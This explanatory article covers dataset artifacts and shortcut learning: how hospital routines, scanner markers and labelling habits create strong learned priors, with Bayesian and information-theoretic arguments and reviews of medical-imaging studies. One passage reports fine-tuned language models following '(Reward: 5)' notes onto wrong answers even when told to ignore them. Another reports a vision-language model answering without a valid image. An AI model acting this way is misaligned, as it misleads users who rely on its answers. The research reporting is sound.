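# Dataset Artifacts That Create Strong Priors in Machine Learning Models, and the Harm They Do Unnoticed

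## Dataset artifacts, priors and evidence

A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, selected, processed or labelled the data, rather than from the subject a machine learning model is meant to learn. For example, watches in advertisements nearly always show ten past ten. Hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, so the look of a bedside image correlates with severe illness. Anatomy textbooks draw the standard body, with two separate kidneys and five fingers on each hand. These regularities are easy to overlook partly because they are not errors in any single picture.

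Models still learn these regularities, which then act as expectations. Such an expectation is usually called a learned prior, a term from statistics. The model acquires it from training data, and it applies before, or regardless of, the evidence in a given case. Evidence is the part of the input that bears on the right answer for that case, such as the angle of the hands on a dial or the outline of the kidneys on a scan. The prior and the evidence usually agree. When they conflict, a strong prior can override the evidence, and it can also produce an answer when there is no evidence. These outputs look no different from ones based on evidence, so people who rely on them get no warning.

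A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere, whether or not any model uses it. A shortcut is a cue that a model actually relies on in place of the intended evidence. Much of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms, but the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this distinction and illustrates it with the task of sorting bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear mostly against water, in nature as well as in photographs, so a model can score well from the background alone. If every waterbird photograph and no landbird photograph also carried the photographer's signature, the signature would work just as well. The survey calls the water correlation "world-induced" and the signature correlation "sampling-induced". Strictly, only the signature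 is a dataset artifact, because the water reflects where the birds live. Either can become a shortcut, and a model that relied on either would misclassify an unsigned photograph of a duck in a field.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler example. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It easily classified new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape, the rule most obvious to people, was the right one.

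### How artifacts enter data

Photographic convention is the most familiar way such artifacts enter datasets. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, noticed that photographers nearly always put the object in the centre of the frame, and that almost all the mugs returned by an image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. Similarly, watch advertisements conventionally show the time as ten past ten. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) presumes that this pose passed from the photographs into training sets, but does not trace how.

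People also tend to record what they find notable. As Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. They estimate that in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, only 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation visible in the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black". *MedPMC* (2026), which describes a dataset built from figures in biomedical articles, warns that such figures may favour unusual cases and unusually clear images. A rare condition may therefore be almost absent from one collection and far too common in another.

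Equipment and clinical workflow leave marks of their own, sometimes literally. The researchers behind *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) labelled 22,012 breast X-rays by hand and found circular skin markers in 22% of them. The public dataset from which the images came had no record of the markers. (The researchers chose part of the sample with the help of a model that looked for such objects, so the share in the whole collection may well be lower.)

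Merging data from different sources can also cause problems. Hospitals differ in their scanners and protocols, which give images a distinctive style, and in how many of their patients have a given disease. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists both differences among the known causes of shortcuts. When images from two such hospitals are combined, the style predicts the disease. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that recognised hospital systems almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the X-ray. It could combine this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to predict reasonably well while learning little about pneumonia. Large general datasets also remain distinguishable after they are merged. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network correctly identified which of three big web datasets an image came from 84.7% of the time,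 compared with 33% for guessing.

Labelling habits matter most in text. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, review several language datasets in which negation words appeared too often under one label, so a model could score well on a reasoning task after seeing only part of the question. They trace many such cases to vague instructions for the annotators. Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by keeping the photographs fixed and changing only what they asked annotators to do. The instructions from two newer projects produced two to three times as many mentions of counts and positions as the original instructions.

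Datasets can also underrepresent some places and people. Paullada and colleagues report that the images in object-recognition datasets come overwhelmingly from Western countries, and that prominent face datasets contain far too few people with darker skin.

### Present, recoverable, used

We can learn little about what a model does from a dataset artifact by itself. At least three claims need separate proof: that the pattern is present in the data, that a model can recover it from the input, and that the model uses it to reach its answers. There is evidence on all three for PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs that researchers use to train and test glaucoma detectors.

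PAPILA's healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, so age correlates with diagnosis in the dataset. Age is also recoverable from the photographs. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to tell from the photograph alone whether a person was 60 or older, and reached an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Sex was hard to predict from the same photographs, with an AUC of 0.64, but classifiers could predict it almost perfectly from chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.98 or more.

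Researchers often say that a model "encodes" a trait. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) defines this as meaning that someone can infer group membership from the model's internal representation of the input at better than chance. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) points out that a model may encode this information without using it for its prediction.

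To test whether glaucoma classifiers rely on age and sex, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removed the traces of both from the internal features of three models and retrained a simple classifier on what remained. Its AUC on PAPILA fell by 0.03 to 0.09. The classifiers could have been using age as a shortcut, or removing age could also have removed signs of disease, since ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. To separate these explanations, Sharma paired glaucoma cases with healthy ones whose ages differed by at most two years, so that age carried almost no information about the diagnosis, and repeated the removal. This time AUC did not fall detectably. That result favours the shortcut explanation, though a sample of 79 pairs is small enough to miss a slight biological overlap. The classifiers had also learned something about glaucoma, since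 they still reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes.

A shortcut in a research classifier harms nobody until someone acts on the classifier's scores, for example when a clinic sends an older person with healthy eyes for treatment because of their score. Showing that this harm occurs takes further evidence about clinics and patients.

### Bayes' rule and the horseshoe kidney

How far should evidence move an expectation? Bayes' rule gives the standard answer, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

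posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities before anyone looks at the case, and the posterior odds are the ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In horseshoe kidney, a bridge of tissue joins the two kidneys into a U, usually at their lower ends. The medical review *Nephron-Sparing Strategies for Tumor-Bearing Horseshoe Kidney* gives a base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the population where the model is used, of about 1 in 500. The case report *Horseshoe kidney with triple renal arteries and an aberrant right testicular artery* gives a range of 1 in 600 to 1 in 400.

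Suppose a scan shows the U so plainly that such a scan is 10,000 times more likely if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. The prior odds are 1 to 499. Multiplying them by this hypothetical ratio gives odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Across the case report's range, the probability stays between 94% and 96%.

Suppose that a model's training data showed the condition only once in 50,000 scans, again an invented figure, and that its prior matches its data. The prior odds are 1 to 49,999, the same scan brings them to about 1 to 5, and the probability is about 17%. The answer changes from "horseshoe kidney" to "two normal kidneys", although the image and the reading of it are the same. For a scan this clear, the answer changes at a prior of about 1 in 10,000.

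Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they use different priors. The prior of 1 in 500 is the condition's frequency among patients, while 1 in 50,000 is its frequency in a dataset.

"Prior" here describes a model's behaviour, meaning which answer it leans towards and how much contrary evidence it takes to shift it. The term does not imply that a neural network carries out the multiplication in Bayes' rule. Researchers dispute whether a network can have a prior in a stricter sense. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, trained networks in a way meant to build a chosen prior into them. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment* on that paper, object that the procedure only gives the network favourable starting weights and leaves its training objective unchanged. This objection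 does not affect the behavioural sense, which does not depend on the mechanism.

### When a prior helps and when it misleads

A prior is useful when the evidence is weak. Suppose a blurred scan is only 20 times more likely if the patient has a horseshoe kidney than if the patient has two normal kidneys. With the correct base rate, the probability of horseshoe kidney is about 4%, so "two normal kidneys" is the sensible report. A model that started from even odds would put the probability at 95% and be wrong about nearly every such patient. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, the priors that help on common anatomy can override what is visible in the rare case.

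Data can distort a prior in either direction, making it too high or too low. If a model had learned from a collection of striking published cases in which 1 scan in 20 showed a horseshoe kidney, it would give the same blurred scan a 51% probability of showing one, and it would start reporting the condition in people who do not have it. A prior that is right for one population can also be wrong for another. Horseshoe kidney is twice as common in men as in women, so an overall rate of 1 in 500 means roughly 1 in 375 men and 1 in 750 women.

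A prior can match the base rate exactly and still be too strong if the model gives the evidence too little weight. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured this in language models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They recorded the probability a model assigned to, for instance, Shakespeare or Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, before and after adding a sentence about the speaker's tastes. They also measured the probability it assigned to that sentence given each author, which gave the likelihood ratio needed to calculate the update Bayes' rule required. On average, every model moved in the right direction but not far enough. On a logarithmic scale, the models whose figures they tabulate covered between 30% and 48% of the required distance. Larger models generally did better, but the largest had only about 14 billion parameters, and the cause of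 the shortfall is unclear.

Those percentages may not apply to medical images, but they show how large the effect could be. At 48%, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 has only the effect that a ratio of about 83 should have. With the correct prior of 1 in 500, the plain scan then gives a probability of 14%, slightly worse than the result with the distorted prior.

A user who reads "two normal kidneys" in a model's output cannot tell whether it came from a clear view of two normal kidneys, a sound prior applied to a poor image, or a bad prior that overrode a good image. Access to the training data would not settle the question. Jones and Glocker argue that for any dataset one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well. For example, a shortage of horseshoe kidneys might mean that the hospital's patients seldom have them, or that whoever assembled the scans left them out. Choosing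 between the two takes knowledge from outside the dataset, which published evaluations seldom supply. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large general-purpose models to medical images. They could confirm a test on independent outside data in 24.5% of the studies, and only ten (1.4%) reported any evidence on calibration (whether a stated 95% is right 95% of the time) or on the model's uncertainty.

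## How training turns a regularity into a strong prior

In the kidney examples, the model's prior matched the frequencies in its training data. Training can also produce a much stronger prior, where a cue that holds in 95% of the training cases decides nearly all of the model's answers. Training changes a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how poorly its predictions fit the correct answers. A prediction that fits because of an artifact reduces the loss as much as one that fits because of the evidence.

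### The small cost of ignoring an image

A vision-language model trains on examples that each contain an image V, a question Q and the correct answer A. The usual loss for each example is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, measured in bits. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 99% gives 0.014 bits, and 1% gives 6.6 bits. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model can lower its average loss by using the image.

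A model that uses both inputs does best if it outputs the true probability of each answer given the question and the image. Its average loss is then H(A | Q, V), a conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows both. A model that ignores the image does best if it outputs the true probability of each answer given the question alone, and its average loss is H(A | Q). (By a standard result, Gibbs' inequality, any other probabilities would raise the loss in either case.) The difference is the whole advantage of reading the image:

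H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The term on the right is the conditional mutual information, which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose the most common answer to a yes-or-no question is right 90% of the time, and the image always settles the answer. The entropy of the answer is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 given the question alone and zero given both the question and the image, so the gap is 0.47 bits per example. If the most common answer is right 99% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.08 bits. If the question is whether a patient has two separate kidneys, and the only exception is a horseshoe kidney in 1 patient in 500, the gap is 0.021 bits. A model could ignore the scans, always answer yes, and be right 99.8% of the time while missing every horseshoe kidney. Each miss adds a large loss, but misses are too rare to raise the average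 loss much.

The algebra is the same if Q stands for a cue inside the picture, such as the look of a bedside X-ray, and V for the rest of the picture. The more reliable the cue is in the training data, the less a model can lower its loss by using the rest of the picture.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss "cannot identify grounding", meaning whether a model's answers depend on the image. That is too strong when the gap is above zero, because the model with the lowest loss does use the image. Their proof supports the narrower claim that if the gap is 0.08 bits and training stops 0.08 bits short of the optimum, the loss alone is not enough to tell which kind of model came out. More data of the same kind does not widen the gap. As they point out, the proof also does not show that training produces a model that ignores images. They suggest that it might, because a vision-language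 model usually starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text, so it can guess well from the question before it has learned to use the image.

They also tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten datasets, with and without the images. On average, the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points for questions about scanned documents, by 13 points for one set of chest X-ray questions, and by about 1 point for a set of difficult medical questions. These gains do not measure the gap itself, because a gain of 1 point could mean either that the images add little or that the models were bad at reading them. Even with the image, the models answered fewer than half of the difficult medical questions correctly.

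A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, questions with a blank or wrong image, and it answered as if the image supported the question 44.7% of the time. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using only ordinary examples with the right images, and the rate rose to 96.4%. Accuracy with the right images also rose, from 49.0% to 56.2%, so the model was still using images. But it now almost always answered, whether or not it had the right image, and ordinary training data contain no examples with missing images to correct this. Part of the rise to 96.4% may come from the short, direct answers in the training examples, since just telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%.

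### Why simple cues win on small datasets

A small gap matters more when the evidence is hard to learn. Networks tend to rely on simple features of their input even where more complex ones predict better, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it as a trade-off between two costs. They treat learning as the task of sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model that predicts the labels, and then the information that the receiver still needs to recover them exactly. For N examples, the best model is the one with the lowest value of

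model cost + N × excess data cost

The model's description takes some number of bits. Encoding the labels with the model's probabilities rather than the true ones takes extra bits, and the average number of extra bits per example is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. The total number of extra bits grows with the dataset, while the length of the model's description stays fixed.

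Suppose a model based on a simple cue takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.5 excess bits per example, while a model based on the intended evidence takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 1,500 and 5,100 bits, which favors the cue, but with 100,000 examples they are 51,000 and 15,000, which favors the evidence. The totals are equal at 10,000 examples, the 4,000-bit difference in description length divided by the 0.4-bit difference per example. A more reliable artifact raises this number. If the cue needed only 0.15 excess bits per example, the totals would be equal at 80,000 examples, and at 0.1 bits or less the cue would always have the smaller total.

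This account is consistent with the previous one, because the best model that ignores the image needs exactly I(A; V | Q) extra bits per example to encode the answers. If reading the image adds 4,000 bits to the model's description and then determines every answer, it shortens the total description after about 8,500 examples when the gap is 0.47 bits. With a gap of 0.08 bits it takes about 50,000 examples, and with the horseshoe kidney's 0.021 bits about 190,000.

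More data can also make things worse. Suppose a third model identifies the hospital from subtle properties of the scan and adjusts its answer to that hospital's disease rate. This model takes 25,000 bits to describe and needs no excess bits to encode the labels, so beyond 200,000 examples its total description is shorter than that of the model based on evidence. It predicts better for the hospitals in the training data but may fail at any other. A dataset therefore has to be large enough that simple shortcuts no longer give the shortest total description, but beyond some size a complicated shortcut can give it. For this reason, Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes protect a model.

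Tests of the theory used a variant of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours. A small network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or higher. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

The second experiment tested whether more data could lead networks away from the evidence. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label correctly at most 85% of the time. Each colour stood for opposite labels in two halves of the data, which made colour useless by itself. A column of pixels at the edge of each image identified its half by showing one of 50 patterns used only in that half. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. Reliance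 on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data the networks switched to the patterns.

The researchers measured how much networks relied on each feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. Across many versions of the task, the dataset size at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt change. The prediction also depends on the networks themselves, because the researchers estimated each feature's model cost by training networks on that feature alone and adding up the excess loss until they had learned it. A "simple" feature is therefore one that that kind of network learns quickly, and the theory uses how fast a network learns each feature separately to predict how the features compete.

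Common training practices can make a model rely more on cues. Many methods penalise large weights because this often improves accuracy on new data of the same kind. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses such a penalty in linear regression, for data in which the label depends only on a core feature but a second feature correlates with the core feature. Without a penalty, the model on average learns nothing from the second feature, but it uses that feature under the penalty that gives the lowest test loss.

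Suppose, for example, that the core feature and the cue each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9, and that the label equals the core feature. Without a penalty, a model gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0. A penalty of 0.1 on the squared weights changes these to 0.725 and 0.225, because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. Someone who chooses the penalty by testing on data with the same correlation will therefore get a model that relies partly on the cue.

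Networks trained on real images also show signs of simplicity bias. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify tissue samples, textiles, terrain and other subjects in which texture matters most. The networks relied mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies in the images, which capture gradual changes such as shading, rather than the high frequencies, which capture fine detail. When the researchers removed those lowest frequencies from all the images and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on images with added fog. The original networks had made little use of the fine texture, although it was better evidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.6%, so the effect depends heavily on the subject.

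### How one cue slows the learning of another

The compression account compares finished models, but the order in which a network learns also matters. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) show that a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model in its first training steps, so they can calculate how fast each feature's influence on the output grows. For the core feature, the rate is proportional to the number of examples in the class times the square of the feature's magnitude. For a cue, they replace the class size with the number of examples in the class that carry the cue minus the number in the other class that do.

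Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each. The cue appears in 950 images of one class and 50 of the other, and its magnitude is twice that of the core feature. The cue's influence then grows 3.6 times as fast (900 × 4 against 1,000 × 1), although the core feature predicts the label better. In a 2024 paper on the foundations of shortcut learning, Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In this example, the cue's greater availability outweighs its lower predictivity.

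Once a cue lets the network classify an example correctly, that example contributes little to further learning. Under the common logistic loss, the size of an example's correction is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. This probability starts at about 50%. If the cue brings it down to 1%, the example contributes 50 times less to learning any other feature, including the real evidence. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the weights. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed it in a 2021 paper.

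LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how far a cue can interfere with learning from the evidence in one simple case. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all of them +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither number indicates the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the artifact. It equals the label in most examples, called the majority group, and gives the wrong label in the rest, called the minority group. The remaining numbers are random. The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights after each batch of examples, and every batch here is new.

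In a very short first phase of training, each neuron's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. Each neuron then pushes the output towards the label that the third number indicates, and its weight on that number grows exponentially. The weights that pick out the XOR rule also grow, but with a head start smaller by a factor of about √*d*. Soon the third number alone determines the output for nearly all inputs.

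The last phase takes up most of the training. By now the network classifies the majority group correctly and with growing confidence, so those examples produce weak gradients. The cue's weights keep growing, but more slowly, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, describes the network after roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third number were absent. With high probability,

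majority-group accuracy ≥ 1 − *d*^(−C) and minority-group accuracy ≤ *d*^(−C)

where *C* is a positive constant. As *d* grows, the first tends to 1 and the second to 0. Guessing would give 50%, so the network does much worse on the minority group than if it had learned nothing.

The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the minority group's share of the data, λ, shrinks faster than 1/log *d* and so vanishes as the inputs get longer. The proof needs this assumption only for the last phase, since the cue also takes over early when the share is constant. But LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that with a constant share, the cue's weights eventually grow so large that the gradients from confident errors on the minority group outweigh the weak gradients from the majority group, and the weights begin to shrink. In their simulations with *d* = 100, several neurons learned the XOR rule after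 about 500 steps if the minority group was large enough. Other neurons continued to follow the cue, so the network never fully lost it.

They also calculated the delay for a single idealised neuron. Starting from the point where the cue's weight has settled, the XOR weight overtakes it after a time of

log(√γ / *s*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = log((1 − λ) / λ)

where *s* is the XOR weight's initial size and the logarithms are natural. If *s* is 0.01, cutting the minority group from 10% of the data to 1% makes the delay 4.7 times as long, and cutting it to 0.1% makes it about 32 times as long. This evidence is preliminary, and nobody has yet proved the same for the whole network.

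Making a network wider may not reduce its simplicity bias. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer networks that start from very small weights. They proved that early in training, the important neurons cluster around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of neurons. For data with an XOR-like pattern, they found that this bias grew stronger later in training.

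### From small networks to large models

These proofs cover small networks that start from random weights, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's covers only a single cue. Large models have many layers, learn from data in which many cues overlap and compete, and have usually learned a great deal before they are trained on a particular dataset. Marty and colleagues suggest that such pretraining lowers the model cost of complex features, so that evidence from fewer examples can outweigh the preference for simpler ones, but they did not test this. Ahmed and colleagues' argument suggests the opposite for vision-language models, because pretraining on text improves the guesses a model can make without the image. Şirin and colleagues report that pretrained image models can also rely on low-frequency shortcuts, though large models can reduce the problem. The theory does not show which effect is stronger.

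Jia and Wu (2026) ran a controlled test on larger models in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three language models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on commonsense multiple-choice questions. All the training answers were correct, but each correct option also had the note "(Reward: 5)" next to it, and each wrong option had "(Reward: 0)". When the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. In the main comparison, models trained without the notes chose it 12% to 16% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" produced an equally strong effect. Telling the models to ignore the note barely helped, as Qwen3 still followed it 97% of the time and Gemma 100%.

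Without the notes, the models still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy overall, but only 32% to 41% on mathematics questions. Models whose training notes had marked the correct option only half the time scored 81% to 87% on mathematics without the notes. The cue may have hindered the learning of mathematics, as gradient starvation would predict, but the two experiments also differed in the form of the notes and the training settings.

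How often a model followed the cue depended heavily on how reliable the cue had been in training. On a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misleading note 5.3% of the time if the notes had been right half the time in training, and 94.6% if they had always been right. The mathematics experiments also tested reliabilities in between. Reliance rose steeply as the notes approached perfect reliability, at a point that varied between models. LaBonte and Muthukumar's results would suggest such a pattern, but the pattern does not show that the same mechanism is responsible. Jia and Wu offer simplicity bias only as a hypothesis, since they did not measure how much simpler it is to follow the note than to solve the task. Their main experiments used at most 8,000 training examples, so it is also unclear whether an equally reliable cue would have as strong an effect if it appeared in pretraining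 data, among many other patterns.

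## Scanners, markers and hospital routines in medical images

Patients who can stand usually have chest X-rays in the radiology department, facing the detector with the X-ray source behind them. The rays pass from back to front, so radiologists call the image posterior-anterior, or PA. Patients too ill to leave bed have the X-ray there, with the detector behind their back and a portable machine in front, which gives an anterior-posterior, or AP, image. The projection, or direction of the rays, changes the picture. In an AP image, the heart looks larger because it is further from the detector, and the shoulders and collarbones often sit differently. Some systems also print text in the image to show that the scanner was portable.

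A network could learn these features as a shortcut for detecting pneumonia because they all correlate with the patient being too ill to get up, although none of them is a sign of the disease.

### The bedside X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, most images came from portable machines on the wards, and 34.2% of all images were labeled as pneumonia. At the Indiana hospitals, where every patient was an outpatient, 1.0% were. In these data, the way hospitals take X-rays correlates with illness.

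Networks can also recover these traces easily. One network had to distinguish portable images taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Looking through the images, the researchers found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images carried distinctive text and were stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white.

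A network can perfectly identify which department an image came from, but this barely helps it predict pneumonia. Although pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), about 93% of these images came from the wards. By these figures, ranking patients by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia model might learn to score portable images higher, but they did not test this directly. The evidence on patient positioning is more direct. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on images in which COVID-19 patients tended to be positioned differently from other patients. When they moved the collarbone region of an image to the top edge, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. The lungs had not changed, so the network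 was using position. Networks could also recognise the projection in images from other hospitals, so they could use it as a shortcut, but the researchers did not alter the projection by itself.

Models should sometimes use these cues. In *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images to see what networks relied on, a radiologist said the diagnosis for one chest X-ray would depend heavily on whether the view was AP or PA. A heart that looks enlarged in an AP image may be normal, and a model that ignored the projection would misread it.

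Being in bed is also evidence about a patient's health, but the doctor already has it. Suppose that a third of a hospital's patients have bedside X-rays, and that 40% of these patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others. The overall rate is then 20%. A model that uses only the projection estimates a 40% chance of pneumonia for every bedside patient, which is correct on average. But if the doctor starts from 40%, knowing that the patient is in bed, and treats the model's score as separate evidence from the lungs, the doctor counts the same fact twice and, by Bayes' rule, reaches an estimate of 64%.

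### The hospital as a clue

Geirhos and colleagues' example of a pneumonia classifier that could recognise hospitals from a metal token comes from a study by Zech and colleagues. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia labels were about as rare at the NIH (1.2%) as in Indiana. They trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, then measured AUC on held-out images.

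| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The highest figure, 0.931, came from the pooled data, while the same network reached only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. The gain comes from comparisons between images from different hospitals. In the pooled data, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would place most images with pneumonia above most images without it. The researchers tested this rule, which ignores the contents of the image, and it reached 0.861.

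A network could follow the same rule because the images contained enough information to identify the hospital. A separate network identified it correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

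To test whether pneumonia networks used this information, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split between the hospitals changed. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on Indiana's. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 on Indiana's. Reversing the rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The higher AUC on the pooled images when the rates differed is strong evidence of a shortcut, since the lungs did not become easier to read.

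The evidence that the shortcut made networks worse at other hospitals is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original, unadjusted data, the network trained on both hospitals even had the highest AUC in Indiana. Pooling the hospitals' data may have improved that network a little while making it look much better than it was. Either way, a hospital that bought it because of the 0.931 would have expected too much of it.

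Part of the difference between the hospitals was an artifact of labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The other two hospitals' labels were stricter. The link a network learned between Mount Sinai and pneumonia therefore reflected both illness among the patients and the way their reports were labelled.

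### Markers and text in COVID-19 images

Developers of early COVID-19 classifiers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another, so every systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this arrangement with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

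They also trained networks on the Spanish images, which all came from the Valencia region and had been published by one research team. The networks again did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the others, although this dataset had looked fairer. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

A fall in performance can have other causes. For instance, the positive images from publications probably showed unusually clear signs of disease, whereas many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps nothing visible in their lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and simpler networks did not close it.

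To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the side markers, arrows and other annotations, and the edges of the image. Such maps can suggest a shortcut but don't measure its effect, so the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These results show that the networks used the markers to make predictions.

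Text printed in an image can also act as a shortcut, and *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* uses an added text label as its example. A caption such as "portable" may reveal where the patient was, and an arrow in a journal figure may point to the abnormality.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance disappeared at other hospitals, and some of the rest could come from cues present in both datasets, such as patient positioning. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both, so any difference in infection rates between men and women could help them predict who was infected. The researchers did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such cues, so the size of the minority is uncertain. Still, good performance at a second hospital does not rule out shortcuts,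 because the same shortcuts may work there.

### Drains, ink and rulers

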